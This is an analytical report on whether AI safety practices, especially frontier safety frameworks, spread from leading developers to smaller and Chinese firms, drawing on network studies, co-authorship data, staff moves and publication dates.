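Hsiao and Christakis therefore ran simulations in which only the network changed. Each had 100 people with an average of seven ties, and people adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had. The ten best-connected people started it. Everyone eventually adopted the behaviour when ties were random, but only slightly more than half did when ties were concentrated on a few people. In further simulations, the behaviour did not spread at all if people waited until 30% or more of their contacts had adopted it.

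The concentrated networks spread behaviour poorly, partly because their hubs had fewer ties to one another. Each hub reached many people, but those people had little else to reinforce the hub's example. Behaviour spread further where well-connected people had ties to each other, because they could support one another's adoption and then pass the behaviour on to others.

### When the core leads and when the edge does

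Four conditions seem to separate the cases in which new practices began in the core from those in which they began at the edge.

| Condition | Favours the core | Favours the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to reputation | The practice is respectable, like the health programmes that central figures adopted first. | The practice might embarrass its first users, as with the programmes that marginal figures adopted first. |
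| Cost | Large organisations can afford it and profit from it, like the accounting firms. | Small organisations have less existing business to lose, like the independent radio stations. |
| Visibility of results | Results are hard to judge, so others rely on the adopter's prestige. | Results are easy to see, so an unknown organisation can prove its case. |
| Need for reinforcement | One example is enough, or core members support one another. | Several examples are needed, and members of the edge have ties among themselves. |

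This table is more a set of hypotheses than a result, because the studies behind it differ in so many ways. None of the field studies varied one condition while holding the others fixed. Most research on contagion also concerns individuals, whereas a company's decision may depend on an argument between its lawyers, engineers and sales staff. As early as the 1970s, *Advances in the Study of Diffusion of Innovation in Health Care Organizations* argued that researchers tended to treat all innovations alike and had rarely asked which features led organisations to adopt them.

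Safety practices differ from one another on all four conditions, so they are unlikely to share a single direction of spread.

Core developers often have a reputational reason to adopt a safety practice first. A company that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons looks responsible even if the test turns out to be useless, so a prominent developer risks little by going first. Other practices can embarrass a company. Letting outsiders examine its unreleased models, or publishing a full account of its own failures, may give critics and competitors something to use against it. The best-known companies attract the most scrutiny, and Becker's and Centola's arguments both suggest that they would rather let somebody else try such practices first.

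It is harder to say whether cost favours adoption by the core or the periphery. Leading developers can most easily pay for a research team or for the computing power that safety tests require. But if a practice delays a release, they lose more revenue than a company with few customers would, even if the small company would find the delay harder to survive. Outside researchers can propose expensive practices without paying for them. This gives them more freedom than Becker's health officers, who had to run the programmes they adopted, but it also means that their ideas don't affect a model until a developer agrees to pay.

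The results of safety work are often invisible, which should help well-known companies. Nobody can easily tell whether a policy prevented a catastrophe or whether none was coming, so other companies may copy the policy because of who wrote it, much as the bank's managers gave special attention to prestigious firms. Practices with measurable results are an exception. If a small research group shows that its classifier blocks more dangerous requests at a lower cost, developers can run it themselves instead of relying on the group's reputation.

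The need for reinforcement probably varies most from one safety practice to another. One company can start an interpretability team whatever its rivals do. A rule against releasing a model until lengthy tests are complete is harder to follow alone, so a developer may want to see several competitors accept it first. Whether that favours the core depends on whether the leading developers have closer ties to one another than the smaller companies and outside researchers do.

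A practice can also face different conditions at different stages. Outside researchers might devise a test that no large company wants to be first to try. A leading developer might then adopt it, and others who cannot judge the test themselves might follow because of the developer's prestige.

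## Who forms the core of AI development, and which ties can be seen

Morgan and colleagues could trace how research topics spread between computer science departments because they knew where thousands of professors had trained and worked. AI developers don't publish this information about their staff, so anyone trying to identify the industry's core has to start with a list of organisations that seem important, and there are several plausible lists that differ from one another.

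### Candidate cores

The most obvious candidates for the core are the developers of the most capable models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. In July, its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed six developers with a model scoring above 50: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), Z AI (51) and Meta (51). Google was not on the list. Moonshot AI and Z AI are Chinese, and SpaceXAI makes the Grok models. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50.

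By mid-November Google had overtaken four of the six. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models ranked above Google's in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In between, in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced a version of the index with new tests. In that version, the best model led the best open-weight model (one that others can download and run) by 12 points, up from 3, and the new tests may explain some of that jump. The leader can also differ between indexes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index from Epoch AI, a research group.

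Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced models, is far more stable. The Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum announced no further members in its news up to February 2026. Only three of July's six leaders are on this list. The Forum accepts companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so the list includes Amazon and Microsoft, although neither had a model above 50.

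The core can also be defined by safety research rather than products. A hand-picked set of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 gives two more lists, one based on each institution's number of papers and the other on its ties to other institutions.

| Candidate core | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| Developers with a model above 50, July 2026 | Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Z AI |
| Developers of the top four models, mid-November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
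| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Institutions with the most papers among the 200 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Institutions with the most central position among the 200 | Elite universities |

Anthropic and OpenAI are in the first four groups, and Google is in three of those four. None of the three companies is near the top of the fifth group.

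### Where to draw the boundary

Laumann, Marsden and Prensky described this difficulty in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (1983). Some researchers accept a boundary that the members recognise, while others impose one that suits their question. To choose members, researchers may select everyone with a certain attribute, everyone who takes part in a certain activity, or everyone with ties to members they have already found. The capability rankings use an attribute, the Forum list uses an activity, and the last row of the table uses ties.

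Each rule affects what a study can find. If researchers treat the Forum's members as the core and find that the core adopts safety practices early, the result comes partly from the Forum's entry requirements. Members must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support third-party evaluations, and show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment.

A network boundary can also be too narrow to reveal a core. If a network included only the six Forum members and counted shared membership as a tie, all 15 pairs would be tied and there would be no periphery.

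Testing whether practices spread outward requires a network that includes anyone who might have started them. For example, METR helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's safety framework, but in a study of companies alone, that idea would appear to have started at Anthropic.

### Co-authorship in 200 safety papers

The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The social scientists who chose them started from landmark papers, followed the work of prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists. They then drew two maps, one of people and one of institutions.

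On the map of people, two authors have a tie if they wrote a paper together. A paper with n authors gives each pair a weight of 1/√(n − 1), which reduces but doesn't remove the extra influence of papers with long author lists. Each author on a two-author paper gets one tie with a weight of 1, while each author on a 26-author paper gets 25 ties with a weight of 0.2, or 5 in total. Geremia and colleagues ignored the strength of ties among Italian academics, partly because project size and journals' authorship rules influence how many papers two people share.

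More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, in which academics and company researchers form distinct clusters. A small group seems to connect these clusters. Fewer than 10% of authors have more than one affiliation across the papers, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of these multi-affiliation authors changed institutions mid-career.

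Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a person needs at least two papers to be a bridge and usually at least two to appear under different affiliations. Someone with only one paper in the set can never lie on such a path, since that person's co-authors all have ties to one another already. A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed where they were and wrote equally many papers.

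In the map of institutions, a tie has more weight when both sides contribute several authors. If a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution, the weight is ln(1 + ab). Ten authors split evenly between two institutions produce a tie of weight 3.3, and a split of nine to one produces 2.3. An institution has a high centrality score if it has strong ties to others with high scores. Universities rank highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote more of the papers than any other institution but rank much lower, because their researchers write mostly with colleagues at the same company.

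The companies may still have influence despite this insularity. A paper written within Anthropic adds no ties to the map of institutions, even if every other developer copies its method. Similarly, high centrality scores alone don't make the universities a core.

The universities' lead may also depend on which papers are in the set. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole set contains. Including every paper from programmes of this kind could more than double the set. Some fellows also give their university as their affiliation, so the university gets credit for work that a non-profit organised.

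### The split between safety and ethics

A much larger study suggests that research on making AI less harmful has at least two centres. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers, split almost equally between safety (topics such as deceptive models and loss of control) and ethics (topics such as bias and accountability).

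The network links 4,564 co-authors who each wrote at least two of these papers. In it, 83.1% of ties connected people on the same side, compared with the roughly half expected if two groups of similar size mixed at random.

That figure probably makes the split look too sharp. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of ties involving a safety researcher went to another safety researcher, and that the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages give exactly 83.1% if everyone counted belongs to one side or the other. But 51% of the 4,564 authors used keywords from both sides, so the calculation must either leave them out or assign them to a side.

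The best-connected 1% of authors again lay on most of the shortest paths between the two sides (58.0%). When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network and would exist without any divide. Their distance results are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs with one person on each side were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

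A search for a single core of "responsible AI" research could merge two communities, as it did with the two countries in the earlier example. Audits for racial bias and tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may well have spread from different places. The study can't show where AI developers fit, because it leaves out preprints and companies' technical reports, where developers publish much of their safety work.

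### Chinese developers

Most evidence about the position of Chinese developers concerns how good their models are. Using data to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford's annual AI Index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within three points of the lead in July, but its successor was 12 points behind on the new version of the index in October.

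None of this settles whether Chinese developers form a periphery, because a company can be seven months behind and still be at the centre of a dense group. They would be a periphery if their ties were mainly to the American leaders, and a second core if they had dense ties to one another and a ring of smaller companies around them.

The few visible ties weakly suggest that Chinese companies form a second core. None of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed joint safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. But companies can sign the same document with little contact, and the co-authorship maps have no Chinese counterpart.

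The two groups can also read each other's work. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, and American developers publish their safety frameworks. If Centola and Macy are right about how demanding behaviour spreads, developers in one country may learn of the other's safety practices by reading, but may need several stronger ties to adopt them.

### Staff moves

Staff moves are more informative than joint papers because they have a direction. The best-known figures come from the 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was about 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

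On a map of these moves, Anthropic looks like the Canadian universities in Elliott and colleagues' study, a dense place where people arrive from elsewhere. The map would be consistent with influence flowing in either direction. Influence flows into Anthropic if newcomers bring their old employers' practices with them, but it flows outward in Amodei's account of recruiting.

Growth also explains some of the imbalance, because a fast-growing company hires more people than it loses. The ratios don't separate safety researchers from other engineers, and they predate the upheavals of 2026.

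Important moves can also start at companies that are on none of the lists in the table above. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple for a pay package worth more than $200 million. A study limited to the Forum's members would miss that tie.

### Ties between rivals

The clearest public tie between two leading developers is a joint exercise from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in early summer, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI tested two Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Outsiders don't know whether either company changed its own tests after seeing how the other worked.

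The Frontier Model Forum connects more companies, but outsiders can see less of what they exchange. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) adds that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's protections) and improved safety protocols. Felstead notes that very few details of the mechanism are public. Nobody outside the Forum can tell which of the 15 pairs of members exchanged anything, or who learned from whom.

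The Forum also has visible ties to outside researchers. Its founding members and several philanthropists set up a fund that gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for SecureBio, a research group, to write a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virology. Developers' safety teams can now use that test, so a safety practice may have spread from outside researchers to the leading companies that helped fund it.

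Other ties are largely invisible:

- **Private information-sharing.** Some secrecy is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those that should stay private.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** Outsiders may know that a researcher changed jobs or that an evaluator examined a model, but not what either of them can pass on.
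- **Informal contact.** Former colleagues and friends at rival companies can trade ideas without leaving any record.
- **Internal practice.** A company may copy a rival's test and never announce it, which hides the adoption as well as the tie.

Core developers can have ties that are not yet public. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks before one of its executives mentioned it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been talking privately before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate. A map drawn in August would have shown neither tie. We can't tell from these cases how many other ties remain hidden, because we only know about the ones that came to light.

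Some of the ties we can't see may not exist. Felstead argues that developers hold back from working together on safety for fear of breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what the law allows. Outsiders can't tell whether lawyers prevented a conversation or companies kept it secret.

Shared membership can also make ties look stronger than they are. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more than 30 companies had joined a new security alliance. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM and Dell among the partners and describes the aim as building open tools for defence. If every pair of members counts as having a tie, 30 companies have 435 ties, against 15 for the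 Forum. By that count, the group with the most ties in the industry would leave out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Microsoft belongs to both groups, so it could link them.

### What missing ties do to a core

Hidden ties interfere most with finding the core when they connect the leading developers. Suppose the ties among A, B and C in the nine-developer network are confidential. The table shows which core a computer finds with the version of the test that Borgatti and Everett recommend, as more of these ties are hidden.

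| Hidden ties among A, B and C | Best-fitting core | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 1.00 |
| One | A, B and C | 0.79 |
| Two | The two developers whose tie is still visible | 0.55 |
| All three | Any leading developer and one of its smaller contacts | 0.40 |

With all three ties hidden, the network splits into three separate stars and no longer has a core. The computer still reports a core, such as A and A1, but five other pairs fit equally well.

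Confidential ties can also hide how a practice spread. If company A passes a new test to company B in a confidential meeting, outsiders see two apparently unconnected companies adopt the same test. They could easily attribute this to independent invention or outside pressure.

Missing ties at the edge have the opposite effect. The core-periphery pattern disappeared when the six smaller developers also formed a ring, so it reappears if the ties in that ring are left out of the data. The industry could therefore look more centralised than it is if small companies and outside researchers cooperate informally and their ties go unrecorded.

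Kossinets studied such errors on a larger scale in *Effects of Missing Data in Social Networks* (2006) by deleting parts of a real co-authorship network of physicists. Leaving out some of the papers made the remaining authors look more clustered than they were, whereas leaving out some authors' responses, as when some people don't answer a survey, made them look less clustered. A set of 200 papers that omits hundreds of others has the first problem, so the separate clusters of academics and company researchers may partly result from how the papers were selected.

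Later methods try to fill the gaps. *Hierarchical Structure and the Prediction of Missing Links in Networks* (Clauset, Moore and Newman, 2008) fits a model of nested groups to the visible ties and uses it to estimate which other pairs are likely to be connected. When known ties were removed from real networks as a test, the method recovered them much better than chance. *Network Structure from Rich but Noisy Data* (Newman, 2018) uses repeated measurements of the same network to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

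Both approaches work poorly when members hide ties on purpose. Methods that predict missing ties depend on those ties resembling the visible ones. In the three separate stars, A1 and A2 share a contact but A and B don't, so a method based on shared contacts would rate the nonexistent tie between A1 and A2 as more likely than the real one between A and B. Repeated measurement helps only if different sources miss different ties. Joint papers, press reports and career records may all miss the same confidential exchange, and their agreement would then look like evidence that it never happened.

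Researchers can still ask whether a conclusion would hold if hidden ties were found. The conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google form a dense group would hold, because each pair already has at least one visible tie and more ties would only strengthen it. There is less evidence that the group has strong ties to other organisations. In February 2026, sharing information with companies outside the Forum was still only a planned pilot. The claim that organisations outside the group have few ties to one another is the weakest part of the case for a core and a periphery, because nobody has mapped those ties and any that were found would count against the claim.

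## How frontier safety frameworks spread between companies

Frontier safety frameworks are public documents, so outsiders can date them, compare them with earlier ones and look for borrowed ideas. Most other safety practices are hard to observe from outside the company that uses them. Frameworks are therefore the best available test of whether other developers follow practices set by the leading ones.

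In a framework, the developer usually names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for it. The developer promises to strengthen its protections before releasing a model that reaches the threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) credits Karnofsky with setting out the general form, which he called "if-then commitments". To adopt a framework fully, a developer must keep these promises as well as publish them.

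### The order of publication

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in its December update. DeepSeek published a policy a year later. The table's last column shows how many of nine common components METR found in each framework in March 2025.

| First published | Company | Framework | Components (of 9) |
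|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 9 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 9 |
| Mid-2024 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 7 |
| Mid-2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework | 5 |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 8 |
| February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 3 |
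| February 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 9 |
| February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 8 |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 9 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 5 |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 3 |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | AI Systemic Risk Management Policy | Not assessed |

Magic is a small American company that builds coding models, Naver is a South Korean internet company, Cohere is Canadian, and G42 is based in Abu Dhabi. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. This independent count fits the dates, since five companies with frameworks at the end of 2024 and seven more early the next year would make 12.

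All twelve companies on METR's list had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Signers promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Eight of the twenty signers did not publish a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The other two published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

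### Three leaders out of twelve

Suppose the core consists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There are 220 possible groups of three among twelve companies, so if the twelve had published their frameworks in random order, the chance of these three coming first would have been 1 in 220, or about 0.5%.

The result looks different if we add Meta and Microsoft to make a core of five. A core that led completely would fill the first five places, which would happen by chance 1 time in 792. This core didn't, because Magic and Naver published before Meta and Microsoft. We can still calculate the chance that the core would do at least as well as it did, either by taking all of the first three places or by taking at least three of the first five.

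The answer also depends on which companies we compare. METR's list includes only companies that published a framework. If we include all twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments and rank the eight without a framework last, the leaders' early start stands out more.

| Core | Companies compared | All of the first three places | At least three of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 12 publishers | 0.5% | 4.5% |
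| The same plus Meta and Microsoft | 12 publishers | 4.5% | 31% |
| The six Frontier Model Forum members | 12 publishers | 9.1% | 50% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 20 signers | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| The same plus Meta and Microsoft | 20 signers | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| The six Frontier Model Forum members | 20 signers | 1.8% | 13% |

The same dates therefore give a chance of anywhere from less than 0.1% to 50%, depending on who counts as core, which companies are compared, and whether the test covers the first three places or the first five. Among the twelve publishers, changing only the definition of core raises the chance from 0.5% to 9.1% for the first three places, and from 4.5% to 50% for the first five.

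Researchers have to choose the core before they count, as with Borgatti and Everett's significance test. There are good independent reasons to pick Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, namely their models and their output of safety papers. But there are also reasons to pick the Forum's members, and for them the order of publication is weak evidence that they led.

### Why going first doesn't show that others copied

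Even the figure of 1 in 220 rules out only a random order, which nobody had proposed. It does not measure the probability that the leaders had no influence.

Leading developers might have written frameworks first even if no company had read another's. The need for a framework, like the need for biological weapons tests, becomes urgent first for the companies with the best models, and those companies also had safety teams that could write one.

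The random-order calculation also assumes that the companies made twelve separate decisions. Seven of them published within a few weeks of the same deadline, so the later part of the list provides much less information than the same number of separate decisions would.

Faster adoption by companies with close ties to the early adopters would be better evidence of copying, but the dates don't show this. Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2023, and the other three all had frameworks by May 2024. Under any of the threshold rules in the nine-developer example, that should have been enough for Microsoft to adopt one too. It published its framework nine months later, after Magic and Naver, neither of which belonged to the Forum. A company of Microsoft's size may need nine months to write a policy, so the delay is only weak evidence against peer influence.

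### METR's part in the first framework

METR, a small non-profit then called ARC Evals, introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's policy as a collaboration with METR, which published its own broader proposal for such policies later the same month.

By October 2023, another company could have picked up the idea of a safety framework from either Anthropic or METR. OpenAI already had a tie to METR, whose staff had tested GPT-4 before its release that March. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 might therefore owe its design to Anthropic, METR or both, and we can't tell which from the fact that it came three months after Anthropic's.

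METR has continued to help companies write frameworks. Its *Published company policies* offers support to developers and links to two example drafts, one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. A later METR (2025) text uses the vocabulary of European regulation, with sections on risk tiers, model reports and responses to serious incidents. METR calls its drafts illustrative and does not recommend them, but companies that use them as templates could end up with similar frameworks without copying each other.

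The order of publication may therefore not show that companies copied one another, because the list might look much the same if METR had persuaded twelve companies one at a time, beginning with those whose models worried it most. Anthropic's contribution could still have been large, because a published company policy shows that a commercial rival is willing to make promises that a non-profit can only recommend.

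### What the documents have in common

GovAI makes the most direct statement about copying: "Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP" (Responsible Scaling Policy). GovAI's researchers study these documents closely, but they don't name the companies or say what each one took from the RSP.

METR's comparison of safety frameworks offers a partial check on whether their contents spread between companies. In August 2024, METR identified nine components that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, security against model theft, conditions for halting development, and a schedule for tests. In March 2025, it looked for these components in the frameworks of the other nine companies and found 57 of 81 possible matches, or 70%.

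The first three companies necessarily score 9 out of 9, because METR drew its list of components from their documents. The list would omit any component that Naver or Cohere had invented, so the comparison can show how closely later companies resembled the leaders but not whether they contributed anything new.

The later companies copied some components much more than others:

| Component | Later companies with it, March 2025 (of 9) |
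|---|---|
| Updating the policy over time | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model | 8 |
| Protections when the model is in use | 8 |
| Internal or external accountability | 7 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 6 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 5 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 4 |

Any company with a security department would probably include the components at the top of this table, even if it had never seen Anthropic's policy. Thresholds and a promise to stop if protections fall short are more distinctive of the original idea, and between three and five of the nine later companies left each of them out. The practice reached twelve companies if every document on METR's list counts as a framework, but METR found only nine companies whose documents contain thresholds.

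Companies' ties predict what their frameworks contain better than when they were published. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three later companies that belong to the Forum, had 25 of a possible 27 components. The other six later companies had 32 of a possible 54. Forum members may have learned from one another, and the Forum has published its own guide to what a framework should contain. But these three are also among the largest companies in the world, and G42 had all nine components without being a member.

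These counts involve judgement. By December 2025 the total for the nine later companies had risen from 57 to 62, but some of the added components belong to Cohere, Meta and Nvidia. METR's list of policies shows no updates for these three companies, so METR seems to have interpreted the same documents differently the second time.

### Traces in the wording

Similar distinctive wording is stronger evidence of borrowing than a similar outline, and the passages METR quotes contain several examples. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", and nine months later Amazon set "Critical Capability Thresholds". OpenAI's first framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft, its longtime partner and investor, used the same four grades. Magic listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its concerns, a phrase METR had used for a model's ability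 to copy itself and acquire resources. G42 described "capability thresholds" that call for stronger safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's wording.

Amazon's phrase is the strongest evidence of copying of these, because two companies are unlikely to have come up with it independently. The four grades are weaker evidence, since security engineers have long rated software flaws on the same scale. Together, the similarities suggest that later companies borrowed from several predecessors, not only Anthropic.

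The risks that later companies chose to cover are also consistent with their having drawn on more than Anthropic's policy. In March 2025 that policy had formal thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research. Eight of the nine later companies covered biological weapons, but only Magic, Microsoft and Amazon covered automated AI research. Seven covered cyberattacks, or eight if we count Cohere's mention of malware. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. A company working only from Anthropic's policy would have been more likely to include automated AI research and less likely to include cyberattacks.

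Some evidence also suggests that companies didn't invent their frameworks wholly independently. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison by Oxford researchers, who found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but differ in terminology and detail, and generally don't refer to the wider literature on risk management. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have established methods for deciding when a risk is too high. If each AI company had worked the problem out for itself, we might expect at least some of them to have started from those methods. The shared structure more likely came from within the AI field, though the source could be METR or the governments that asked for frameworks, as well as rival companies.

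### The White House and Seoul

Governments began asking for similar commitments before the first framework appeared. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House to test their models before release for dangers such as biological and cyber threats. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, made similar pledges in September.

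These pledges may have helped prompt the earliest frameworks, since Anthropic published its framework two months after the first group signed. But they can't explain why the other companies took longer. All seven companies in that group made the same promise on the same day, yet OpenAI took five months to publish a framework, Google took ten, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took nineteen. Inflection AI still had no framework at the end of 2025.

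The Seoul commitments explain much more. Three companies had frameworks before the summit, and one of them, Google DeepMind, published its framework only days before, when it may well have known what governments were about to ask for. Nine more companies, all signers, followed within ten months, seven of them around the deadline. No company that hadn't signed appears on METR's list. The adoptions clustered in time and had no clear relation to the companies' ties with the first adopters, as we would expect if they had a common cause.

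Companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning a framework had less to lose by promising one. So some of the nine might have published one without the summit, though probably not all in the same few weeks.

The commitments also resembled policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. They asked companies to define thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, to explain what they would do if a model reached them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds. If governments took the design from those policies, Anthropic and OpenAI did influence Amazon and Naver, but through a summit rather than through recruiting, customers or admiration. This would still be outward influence, but it would give much less support to Amodei's "market-like forces", because the later companies acted when governments set them a deadline.

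All six Forum members published a framework, but only six of the other fourteen signers did. If twelve of the twenty signers were picked at random, the chance of including all six Forum members would be about 1 in 42. Contact with other members may have made it embarrassing to break the promise. However, Forum members also have more money and public attention than most of the other signers, and the Forum requires its members to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks. That requirement alone could explain the difference.

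### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese signers had published a framework by the end of 2025. Zhipu AI, also known as Z AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined afterwards.

Some of the language spread to China. The Carnegie Endowment found that the pledge 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely resembled the Seoul commitments, with promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can and can't do. Zhang and colleagues report that an updated version in July 2025 added a commitment to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and attracted five new companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

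Leading Chinese AI companies rarely published safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine models had one by launch. The companies may have tested more than they disclosed. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Counting published results could therefore miss Chinese companies that adopted safety testing but didn't disclose it.

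China's first detailed framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, rather than from a large company. They published it in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. For biological risks, it recommends some of the question sets that American developers use, including one that Anthropic used to test Claude.

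Several developers then took safety measures in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of Z AI's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. Later in October, Moonshot AI removed data about cyberattacks from the training data for its new model, which it planned to let anyone download. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

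DeepSeek's policy followed on 3 December, more than three years after Anthropic's. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how it sorts unreleased models into three tiers, separately for each kind of risk:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest model that anyone can already download. DeepSeek may release it after an ordinary safety assessment.
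- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest downloadable model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare its risks with the red lines, reduce them, and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** the model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may let people download it only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

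The contents of this policy don't suggest that DeepSeek took it directly from Anthropic. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy's red-line categories refer to the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost exactly the four in the European Union's Code of Practice, which also uses the term "systemic risk" that appears in the title of DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek's tiers, like Moonshot's aim, are based on how a model compares with its competitors, while Anthropic's thresholds are based on what a model can do. An unchanged DeepSeek model can therefore drop from L2 to L1 if another company releases a stronger downloadable model.

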